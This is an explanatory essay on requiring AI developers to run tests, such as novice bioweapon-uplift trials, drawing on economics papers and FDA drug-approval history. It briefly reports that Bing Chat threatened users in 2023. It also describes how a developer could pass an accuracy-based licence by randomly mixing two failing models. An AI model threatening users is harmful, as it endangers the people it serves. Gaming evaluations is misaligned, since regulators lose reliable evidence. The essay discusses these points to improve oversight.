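# Mandated experiments as a source of evidence on AI risks

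## What a mandated experiment is and what evidence regulators lack

A mandated experiment is a test or trial that a law or regulator requires a company to run or submit to, and whose content the law or regulator at least partly specifies. Drug regulators have ordered such studies for decades. In artificial intelligence, the idea mostly applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier as long as it is no more than a year behind the best. A government orders an experiment to get risk evidence that nobody would otherwise produce.

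In 2026 the developer Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help people make biological or chemical weapons. It judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR then assessed the conclusion about novel weapons using the evidence Anthropic had made public. A regulator with no power to order tests is in much the same position. It can read and doubt the developer's account, but it cannot get evidence on questions the developer did not investigate.

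Most of what a developer reports comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations involve only the model, but finding out whether amateurs get real help requires studying people, usually in a randomised trial. Researchers assign participants to groups by chance so that they can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one such trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. One group had ordinary internet access, with AI models blocked on the device and on the network. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

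A trial's conclusion depends on its endpoint, the outcome it measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measured accuracy on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. This is a large effect on computer tasks, but a regulator who worries about somebody growing a virus in a laboratory needs a trial with an endpoint measured in the laboratory.

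### What it is not

A duty to disclose covers tests the developer has already chosen to run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required companies to report certain test results for powerful models to the government (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). If a rule requires only existing results, a developer that has never run a trial with novices has no trial results to report and still complies fully.

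An audit can leave the same gap. Illinois's SB 315, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. The auditor checks whether the company does what the law and its own framework call for. If neither calls for a trial with novices, the company can pass every year without anyone learning whether its models help novices. Some proposed audits are closer to mandated experiments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their own evaluations and set the metrics. If a rule made that kind of audit compulsory and specified some of the tests, the audit would include a mandated experiment.

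Approval regulation is the related policy that people most often have in mind, usually under the name "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a regime in which a firm must test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and the regulator uses the data to decide whether the firm may take it. In an earlier draft, Carpenter (2024) described this as "mandatory experimentation" linked to a regulatory veto. A government can also require experiments without holding a veto, and might use the results to write a rule, warn the public, or conclude that no action is needed. But it then gives up leverage, because a firm that needs the regulator's consent has a reason to test more than it otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. Without a veto, the government has to put pressure on firms in some other way, such as through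 fines. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for both compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models and legal authority for the government to block or delay a dangerous release.

Governments also try out policies. In a regulatory sandbox, officials supervise companies operating new products and adjust the rules as they learn. Supporters point to the British sandbox for financial technology, whose participants raised significantly more capital than comparable firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). This finding is about the sandbox and doesn't measure how dangerous any product in it was, which is what a mandated experiment is meant to find out.

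### Why the evidence is missing

Developers hold nearly everything that a study of a frontier model needs, starting with the model in a testable state. OpenAI's filters against hazardous questions were off for the biology tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. With the filters on, SecureBio would partly have been measuring the filters. Few outsiders get this kind of access. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as any customer at the end of 2025, and Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get little information and time as well. Hardly any outside evaluations cover the systems that developers run internally, which may include models they never sell.

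Information about how people use the models is even scarcer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 transparency index on which large developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects once in use. Regulators also lack expertise. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Tech Policy Press notes that the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with companies. By 2026 it had agreements with five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

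Most importantly, developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for trials at seven developers that tested whether AI helps people acquire bioweapons, and found one, Anthropic's. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with basic internet resources and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. Groups that small can show little beyond a large effect. The other six developers had reported no such trial, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran no trial or ran one without reporting it.

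Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping quiet about risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote standard legal advice that warns engineers against putting product dangers in writing, because a court may later see the document. They also note that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A test that might come out badly could create the kind of document the lawyers warn about, and the surest way for a company to avoid that is not to run the test.

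A mandate will not fill all of these gaps. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator can lack evidence: it may never hear of a laboratory, it may never see some tests, somebody may modify a model after it is checked, or the tests may miss the dangerous behaviour even though the regulator sees them in full. Ordering developers to run a specified test addresses tests they skip or keep to themselves. It does not help with unknown laboratories, and if officials specify the wrong test, they will get a misleading result that carries government approval.

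### What "independent" can mean

Most proposals for compulsory testing ask for independent testing, which can refer to at least four things: who chooses the question, who runs the test, who pays, and who controls publication. A study can be independent in some of these respects but not others. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, two contractors supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric. But Anthropic chose the question and published the result in its own system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings itself, but it depended on OpenAI's decision to share the model. MCNAIR could choose its own questions and publish its findings, but it was reviewing tests that others had run.

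The common label "third party" hides these differences. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. By that definition, the auditor an Illinois developer hires looks more like a second party. So do the evaluators in a Massachusetts bill that, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, would require developers to hire somebody to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

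Brundage and colleagues think that paying evaluators regardless of the result is too weak a safeguard on its own, since an evaluator may still expect the next contract, or the next round of access, to depend on a friendly finding. They report that most outside assessments run under confidential, individually negotiated contracts that let the developer influence the timing, the scope and what becomes public. For a mandated experiment, the choice of question probably matters most, because even honest testers with secure funding and full freedom to publish cannot report on a risk that their terms of reference leave out.

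### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Any plan to mandate experiments enters a dispute over how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, called for a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They have reason to worry, because a rule based on a guess can miss the danger and still impose burdens. Many who share this view also want to know the marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what a search engine already makes possible. An experiment can measure this by including a control group that has only the internet.

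Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively and fund or employ much of the research community, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks. They also allege that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not answer the article's argument.

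A distinction between two kinds of rule at least partly answers it. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, through duties such as registering models or assessing risks. Casper and colleagues think limited evidence is a reason to adopt these rules at once, because they produce the evidence. One of their fifteen proposals would require independent third parties to assess the risks of frontier systems. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, China, the EU and South Korea had this requirement only in part, and Brazil, Canada, the UK and the US did not have it.

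The argument for process regulation is strongest when a rule imposes little burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a process rule practically negligible, but their example is registration, which at worst creates some unnecessary paperwork. An eight-week trial with recruited novices is much more burdensome, and if a model must stay off the market until the trial ends, the rule also restricts what the developer may do. The case for process regulation is therefore not enough to justify a mandated experiment. Someone also has to show that what regulators would learn from that experiment is worth the burden.

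By June 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and four of his co-authors from 2024 worked on the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence. It counts simulations, historical comparison and reasoned prediction as evidence alongside observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The two sides still disagree about what a government should do while it waits for evidence. Calling for more research can be a way to stall, as when tobacco companies backed organisations that called for more studies long after the link between smoking and cancer was clear. A government that orders a trial and promises to do nothing until the results are in has adopted the high evidentiary bar.

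### "Trust but verify"

The California report's formula for acting under uncertainty is "trust but verify". It favours trusting developers because they understand their models better than anyone else does, but also verifying their claims because other industries have understood their products well and misled the public about them. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require developers to publish information about risks and safety practices, and should enable others to check it. They recommend encouraging third-party evaluation, protecting employees who report wrongdoing, and giving a legal safe harbour to good-faith researchers who probe models for flaws when developers' terms of service forbid it.

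California put a version of this into law in 2025 as SB 53, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The law's stated aim is to generate evidence for later policy, though Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. This kind of verification requires a claim that an outsider can test, such as Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare weapons experts. If a developer has made no claim about a risk, there is nothing to verify, so a regulator who wants to know about that risk needs the power to order a test.

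## Deciding whether to require experiments and what the results will trigger

A duty to disclose known risks is less demanding than an order to test, but it can leave gaps in the evidence and even give firms a reason to test less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) worked out when firms would test less under such a duty.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

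In one model, a firm sells a product without knowing how dangerous it is to buyers, and can pay for a test to find out. The firm can advertise a good result and hide a bad one if the law doesn't require disclosure. If the law does require it, a bad result drives customers away, so the test is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for one.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it never tests its product or says nothing about the result, 130 if a test shows that the product is safe, and 20 if a test shows that it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 20%, and the test costs 10. If the firm may withhold the result, it will test, because it can expect 114 (80% of 130 plus 20% of 100, minus 10) instead of 100. If it must publish the result, it can expect only 98 from testing (80% of 130 plus 20% of 20, minus 10), so it won't test. The public then learns nothing,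 whereas under the laxer rule it would have heard about a good result.

This firm would pay up to 24 for a test if it could withhold the result, but only up to 8 if it had to publish it. A disclosure law deters the firm from testing if the test costs between 8 and 24.

The example leaves out that buyers may infer something from silence. If they knew that every such firm tests, they would take silence to mean a bad result, and a firm would gain nothing by hiding one. Polinsky and Shavell's buyers are suspicious but cannot be sure, because a silent firm may have found a danger or may have thought the test too expensive to run. A silent firm then loses some sales, but fewer than it would by disclosing a very bad result. Firms still test more when they may keep quiet than when they must disclose the results, and society can be better off under either rule. Polinsky and Shavell could not find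 a simple condition that determines which rule is better. The silence of most AI developers about bioweapons trials is ambiguous in the same way.

Strict liability removes the difference between the two rules. It makes a firm pay for any harm its product does, however careful the firm was. Buyers know they will get compensation, so news about the risk does not change what they buy, and the firm loses no sales by publishing. (The gap between 114 and 98 in the example is the expected loss from a 20% chance of losing 80 in sales.) The firm still has some reason to test, because it can set a better price if it knows what harm it will have to pay for. A negligence rule, which makes firms pay only if they were careless, does not remove the difference. In the model every firm takes enough care to escape liability, so buyers bear the harm and still worry about it.

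Relying on strict liability for the worst AI harms would be risky. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be the developer's customers, and no company could compensate them all. A developer facing a bad result may also worry more about lawsuits, investors and new regulation than about lost sales, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the loss.

A duty to test stops firms from avoiding disclosure by not testing. If the firm in the example must both test and publish, it earns 98 instead of 100, and the public learns the truth even when the product is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly regulate testing. They doubt that it can, citing US rules that required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame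 for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A firm required to run one test still has the same reasons to avoid others.

### Testing on a limited number of users

Polinsky and Shavell describe firms that avoid bad news, but other firms may be so confident that they expect none. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask how a government should regulate a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. They treat this as honest disagreement, like that among AI's pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown. The regulator cannot see what a given developer believes.

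The model has two periods and one developer, whose product benefits its users but may harm everybody. The harm grows with the number of users, and nobody knows how large it will be. In the first period the developer can release the product to everyone or, as an experiment, to a limited number of users, m. The chance of learning something from a limited release is (m/k)^a, where k is the number of users at which learning becomes certain and a, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance rises. If k is 10,000 and a is 0.5, the chance of learning something is 10% with a release to 100 users and 50% with a release to 2,500.

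The first few users provide the most information, so when a full release looks too dangerous, a small one is worth trying. The best size balances what society gains later from knowing the result against the expected harm from exposing one more user now. If R is the ratio of that gain to that harm, and N is the whole population, the best number of users to expose, m, is k × (a × R × N/k)^(1/(1−a)), up to a maximum of k. A developer calculates too high an R because it ignores most of the harm to other people and thinks harm is less likely. It therefore exposes too many users, or skips the test and releases to everyone.

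Economists usually suggest making the developer pay for the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk and the developer can pay in full, but fails when the developer and society disagree about the risk. Suppose a release is worth 50 to a developer, and society sees a 10% chance of damage costing 1,000. The expected damage is 100 by society's estimate, so the release should not go ahead. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only 10, so it releases the product. A developer that is certain its product is harmless will release it however much it would have to pay for harm.

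The regulator could instead charge developers in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. But to get the size of the test right, it would have to adjust each developer's charge to what that developer believes. Optimists should be charged more, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. If the regulator charged everyone the same rate, that rate would be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. First, the regulator allows a full release if it expects little harm, and otherwise limits the release to the best number of users, m. Every developer in the model wants at least m users, so each one releases up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what any of them believes. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to let the developer release to everyone or order it to withdraw the product. If the regulator learned nothing from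 the limited release, the product stays off the market. The rule also works if developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

The developer in this model tests its product by selling it, so it makes money from the test and the regulator only has to limit those sales. In a laboratory trial with paid novices, the developer spends money, earns nothing and may get bad news, so it has the same reasons for reluctance as Polinsky and Shavell's firms. A limit on sales won't make it run that trial, so the regulator has to order it. Guerreiro and colleagues leave fixed testing costs out of their main model, but they note that such costs would leave some products neither tested nor released.

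### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Three years earlier, in a paper also called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the same economists (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) had instead recommended combining compulsory testing with liability, without requiring regulatory approval. In that paper's model, developers also chose how novel to make their algorithms, and more novel algorithms carried more uncertainty about harm. The model assumed that everyone agreed on the odds of harm and that a test on a tiny number of people would reveal the harm in full.

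Requiring approval after testing was not enough there, because developers still took risks on algorithms that were too novel. Unlimited liability solved this problem, but a real company's losses are limited. Mandatory testing combined with limited liability came close to the best outcome, except when a product was so familiar that testing it wasted time. In *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (Kellogg Insight, 2024), Rebelo compared testing such products to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour.

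In the 2026 version, the algorithm already exists, so liability isn't needed to keep developers from taking excessive risks on novel ones. Liability is also a weaker deterrent because optimistic developers don't expect to pay damages. The 2026 version relies on the regulator's decision instead. Real developers choose how novel their models are and also disagree with regulators about risk, but neither version of the paper includes both. That seems a good reason to keep liability alongside a testing mandate and not to treat either version's policy as proven.

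### Where the two-stage rule could fail

The second stage is useful only if a developer can withdraw the product. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. Kellogg Insight says that even withdrawing ChatGPT is "all but impossible", because so many open-source applications use the same underlying technology. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no value, so the regulator should allow or forbid the product based on the harm it expects. This is rather crude, because a developer that cannot withdraw a model from existing users can still withhold it from new ones.

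The harm must also show up in the test. A limited release is a good way to find faults that affect many users a little, but a poor way to find the rare user who wants to kill people. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon with a model, a release to 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including even one. A regulator worried about such users should order an experiment that tests for the danger directly, for instance by asking novices to attempt a harmless version of the task. Limited releases can still be useful for other risks, and developers sometimes do them without an order. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

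A harder problem is that the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator is right by assumption whenever it disagrees with the developer. In practice, a regulator who is too fearful would hold back useful products, and one too influenced by industry would let harmful ones through. Guerreiro and colleagues name capture by dominant firms as a significant risk. Still, an experiment is a better response to disagreement than a ban, because the result can show that either the regulator or the developer is wrong.

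### Whether waiting teaches more than using

A test that delays a release also delays its benefits. How much the delay matters depends on whether society learns about a technology by studying it or by using it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for slower adoption. In its model, a new technology may bring a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as it gains confidence. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If it does, it comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. Under these assumptions full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves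 faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. They warn that these conclusions depend on their assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use, and is more likely to do so the more the technology is used. Society then learns nothing by waiting, and if a government can undo adoption, it may do best to let everyone use the technology at once, find out quickly and pull back if necessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar view when he told an interviewer that the way to address AI's risks was to "ship product and learn".

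Adding some invented figures to Gans's set-up makes the disagreement easier to judge. Suppose wide use of a product brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 300 in each period. A full release reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and a release at half scale has a 50% chance of revealing it. A laboratory test also has a 50% chance of finding the harm, but takes up the whole first period. If no harm appears, the regulator allows full use in the second period. The table shows the expected gain to society from each plan, ignoring the cost of the laboratory test.

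| Plan | If release can be undone | If release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone at once | 60 | −10 |
| Release at half scale, then decide | 27.5 | 10 |
| Test in the laboratory, then decide | 30 | 30 |

On the evidence available at the start, the product's expected damage of 105 slightly exceeds its benefits of 100. If release can be undone, releasing the product is still worthwhile for the evidence it provides, as Gans argues. The laboratory test would have to catch harm about 93% of the time to do as well. If release cannot be undone, a full release is the worst plan, and a laboratory test that catches harm only 22% of the time is better than the half-scale release. The case for requiring experiments before release is therefore strongest where a mistake would be permanent, and even a mediocre test can be worth having there.

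Gans thinks laboratory tests work when the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, as with many drugs and building materials. He is more doubtful where people change their behaviour in response to what is being tested. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and have broader effects once everyone uses it. By the same reasoning, an experiment can provide better evidence on whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work than on what a decade of chatbots will do to schools. His Project Syndicate essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development.

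The length of the test matters too. The table assumes that the laboratory plan takes up half the product's life, which is a harsh assumption. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) argue that compulsory testing is nearly optimal in practice because the test takes up only a small part of the time people will use a product. This argument is less reassuring for frontier models, because developers may replace them within months, and an eight-week trial then takes up a good part of a model's time at the frontier. A regulator can avoid the delay by ordering a trial that runs after release, but it then loses the chance to prevent an irreversible mistake.

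Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together, for a technology that nobody can scale back. They recommend a limit on how far a company may expand in each period, which the regulator raises as favorable evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The company may expand more slowly than the limit allows if it has private reasons for caution, and in the model this never makes society worse off. A mandated experiment fits this policy well, since the regulator can use the result to decide whether to raise the limit. The regulator may still need to wait, because some side effects appear only after months or years.

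### Choosing what a result will trigger

An experiment helps a regulator decide only if some possible result would change what happens next. In the table, the laboratory test is worth 30 because the regulator refuses the product when the test finds harm. If it would allow the product anyway, the same plan is worth −5, which is worse than never releasing. So a government should decide what each result will trigger before it orders the test. It can simply publish the result, make the developer reduce any danger found, or block the release.

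Publishing the results is the mildest consequence, and sometimes it is enough. In the earlier example, a firm earns 130 from a product shown to be safe and 20 from one shown to be dangerous. If it could fix the danger for 40, it would do so without being ordered to. It would also test voluntarily, since the prospect of a fix raises its expected earnings under forced disclosure from 98 to 112. But this depends on buyers caring about the danger. A company that uses a model to write software has little reason to drop it even if the same model could help a stranger grow a virus. When the harm falls on outsiders, publication works mainly by prompting legislators, insurers and courts to act, and they may be slow.

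A duty to mitigate does not depend on buyers. If a trial shows that a model gives novices too much help, the developer must act, perhaps by strengthening its filters or restricting who can use the model. The public keeps most of the benefits, and the developer has less to fear from the test than if a bad result meant losing the product. The duty works less well when nobody knows how to fix the problem. Someone also has to decide whether the fix is good enough, which may take another test. The duty becomes a veto if the model must stay off the market in the meantime.

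Carpenter and Ezell's case for a veto is that it gives firms a reason to test well, which the same figures can illustrate. Under a bare duty to test, the firm earns 98 by testing and 100 by not testing, so it will look for the cheapest test that satisfies the law. Suppose instead that it cannot sell anything without the regulator's consent, which requires a test showing that the product is safe. The firm then earns 80% of 130, minus 10, or 94, by testing, and nothing by not testing. A careless study that fails to convince the regulator also earns nothing, so the firm no longer gains by testing carelessly.

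This seems right about effort but less convincing about honesty, because a firm with 130 at stake also has a strong reason to make a dangerous product look safe. The threat must also be believable. If a developer expects officials to give in once a popular model is ready for sale, a formal veto will not make it test any better. Koh and Sanguanmoo address this problem by showing that, of the policies with the same guarantee, their speed limit is the only one a regulator would still want to carry out later.

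A veto also needs a pass mark, and developers can game a badly designed one. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a licence based on test results can exclude every developer that breaks a requirement and none that meet it, if the regulator sees only how a system behaves. The main condition is that a random mixture of failing systems must also fail. Checklists often break this condition. If a rule requires 70% accuracy for each of two groups of people, a model that scores 90% and 60% fails, and so does one that scores 60% and 90%. But a company that sends each query to one of the two models at random scores 75% for both groups and passes without improving either model. The paper shows that tightening the rule to catch such mixtures also excludes some developers that comply.

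These difficulties are the best argument for gathering evidence without a veto, at least at first. An agency that has never seen the results of a certain kind of trial cannot know what score should stop a release. If every trial could block a product, developers would fight over the design of each one, and OpenAI already objects to frequent compulsory reviews. If the results can't block a release, officials can order a trial just to find out how large an effect is, then use what they learn to set a pass mark later. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues that approval regulation for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, lists several measures that governments should pursue before applying it.

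If the government starts requiring experiments without the power to block a release, a dangerous model may already be on sale when the evidence arrives. That is probably acceptable when the developer can reverse or repair the harm. But if nobody can undo it, the government would do better to hold at least a temporary power to delay release, even if its first tests are poor, and to say in advance which results would make it use that power.

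## How drug regulators make companies run trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a drug until trials show that it works, but Congress took more than fifty years to give it that power. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, but a company did not need permission to sell a new drug.

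In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, using diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, the company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates around the country. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people died. Selling an untested medicine was legal. The FDA could seize this one only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none.

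A 1938 law made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. The FDA still could not demand proof that a drug worked.

The next disaster happened mostly abroad, where thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. But the company didn't need the FDA's consent to have doctors try the drug on patients. It had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors, and thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States.

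Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective, the FDA had 180 days to decide instead of 60, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA missed the deadline. The FDA also gained control over experiments on people. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, which the 1938 law already covered. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting before the scandal, after hearings on drug prices and advertising. By then, companies were also able to meet it. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards grew along with pharmacology, statistics and the methods that cancer researchers had developed for testing treatments in phases.

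### One drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a new pill for type 2 diabetes. The company chooses the disease, proposes the studies and pays for them. It also pays the FDA a fee, more than $4 million in fiscal 2025, to review the results. The FDA rarely runs a trial itself. It decides whether the company may start testing on people, comments on the design, and judges the evidence at the end.

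| Step | Main question | Usual number of people | What the FDA sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Is the pill safe enough to try on people, and at what dose? | None | Results, when the company asks to start human trials |
| Phase 1 | How much can people tolerate, and what does the body do with it? | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | The plan in advance, and serious side effects as they occur |
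| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and at which dose? | Up to several hundred patients | The same, plus results before the main trials begin |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in the patients who would take it? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | The plan, the records of individual patients and the clinics |

Before Phase 1, the company sends the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can halt it later if patients seem to be in danger. An ethics board must also approve the plan. Since 2022 the law has let companies use other methods in place of animal tests.

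The most important negotiation comes before Phase 3. In its draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks companies to discuss their approach with it no later than the end-of-Phase 2 meeting. The company proposes which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with, which endpoint to measure and how to analyse the data. For a diabetes pill, the endpoint might be a measure of average blood sugar, a surrogate for the complications that patients care about. The company can ask for a written agreement on the design, which the FDA can depart from only if an important scientific problem comes to light.

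Settling all this in advance lets the company know what it has to show before it spends the money, and prevents it from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. It doesn't guarantee a good comparison, though. Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, then senior FDA officials, acknowledged in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that critics had faulted the agency for letting companies test new drugs against treatments that Americans no longer used.

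A company also finds it hard to hide a trial. A 2007 law requires it to enter most trials after Phase 1 in a public registry within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and normally to post the results within a year of the trial's end. Companies and other sponsors often post results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average wait for results exceeded a year. Still, anyone can see that a registered trial took place and ask what happened to it.

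After the trials, the company submits everything in a huge dossier. FDA statisticians receive data on individual patients, so they can rerun the company's analysis or try a different one. Inspectors visit clinics to compare the data with patients' records, and also check the factories. The FDA usually takes six to ten months to decide. European regulators long accepted summaries of the data and weaker experiments. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe later moved towards the stricter American approach, contrary to the common fear that countries will compete to have the loosest rules.

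The veto also influences companies that have already won approval. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so a company expects to seek approval from the same officials for another drug in a few years. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives even a profitable company a strong reason to behave well, because a good reputation can make the next approval faster and more likely.

### How many trials are enough

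The 1962 law called for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two pivotal trials, the large late trials on which an approval rests. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results for a similar drug. By 2017 the most common number of studies per approval in Kaplan's data was one. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. The FDA would still ask for two trials in some cases, such as when the way a drug works is poorly understood or when the trial measures only a surrogate.

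By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. Prasad and Makary accept these figures but think they matter less now, because companies know much more about a drug's biology before they start a trial.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that knowledge. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their pivotal trials, and a trial correctly passes a working drug 90% of the time. If only 100 of the drugs work, a single trial passes 90 of them along with about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the approved drugs don't work. Requiring a second trial cuts the expected number of useless drugs approved to less than one, but also rejects nine more drugs that work. If 500 of the drugs work, a single trial passes 450 of them and about 12 useless ones, which is under 3% of approvals. One trial is therefore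 a reasonable standard only when companies are good at picking which drugs to test.

The FDA's draft advice from June 2026 takes account of this. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong outside evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without that evidence, the company needs a highly persuasive trial, ideally one that measures deaths or irreversible harm in a broad group of patients. If the drug's biology is poorly understood, the FDA may also set a stricter statistical standard than 2.5%. Companies can still run two trials, and the FDA thinks two different trials may persuade better than two identical ones, because the same hidden flaw is less likely to spoil both. The maker of the diabetes pill could test it first in patients who have tried only diet and exercise, then in patients already taking two or three other drugs.

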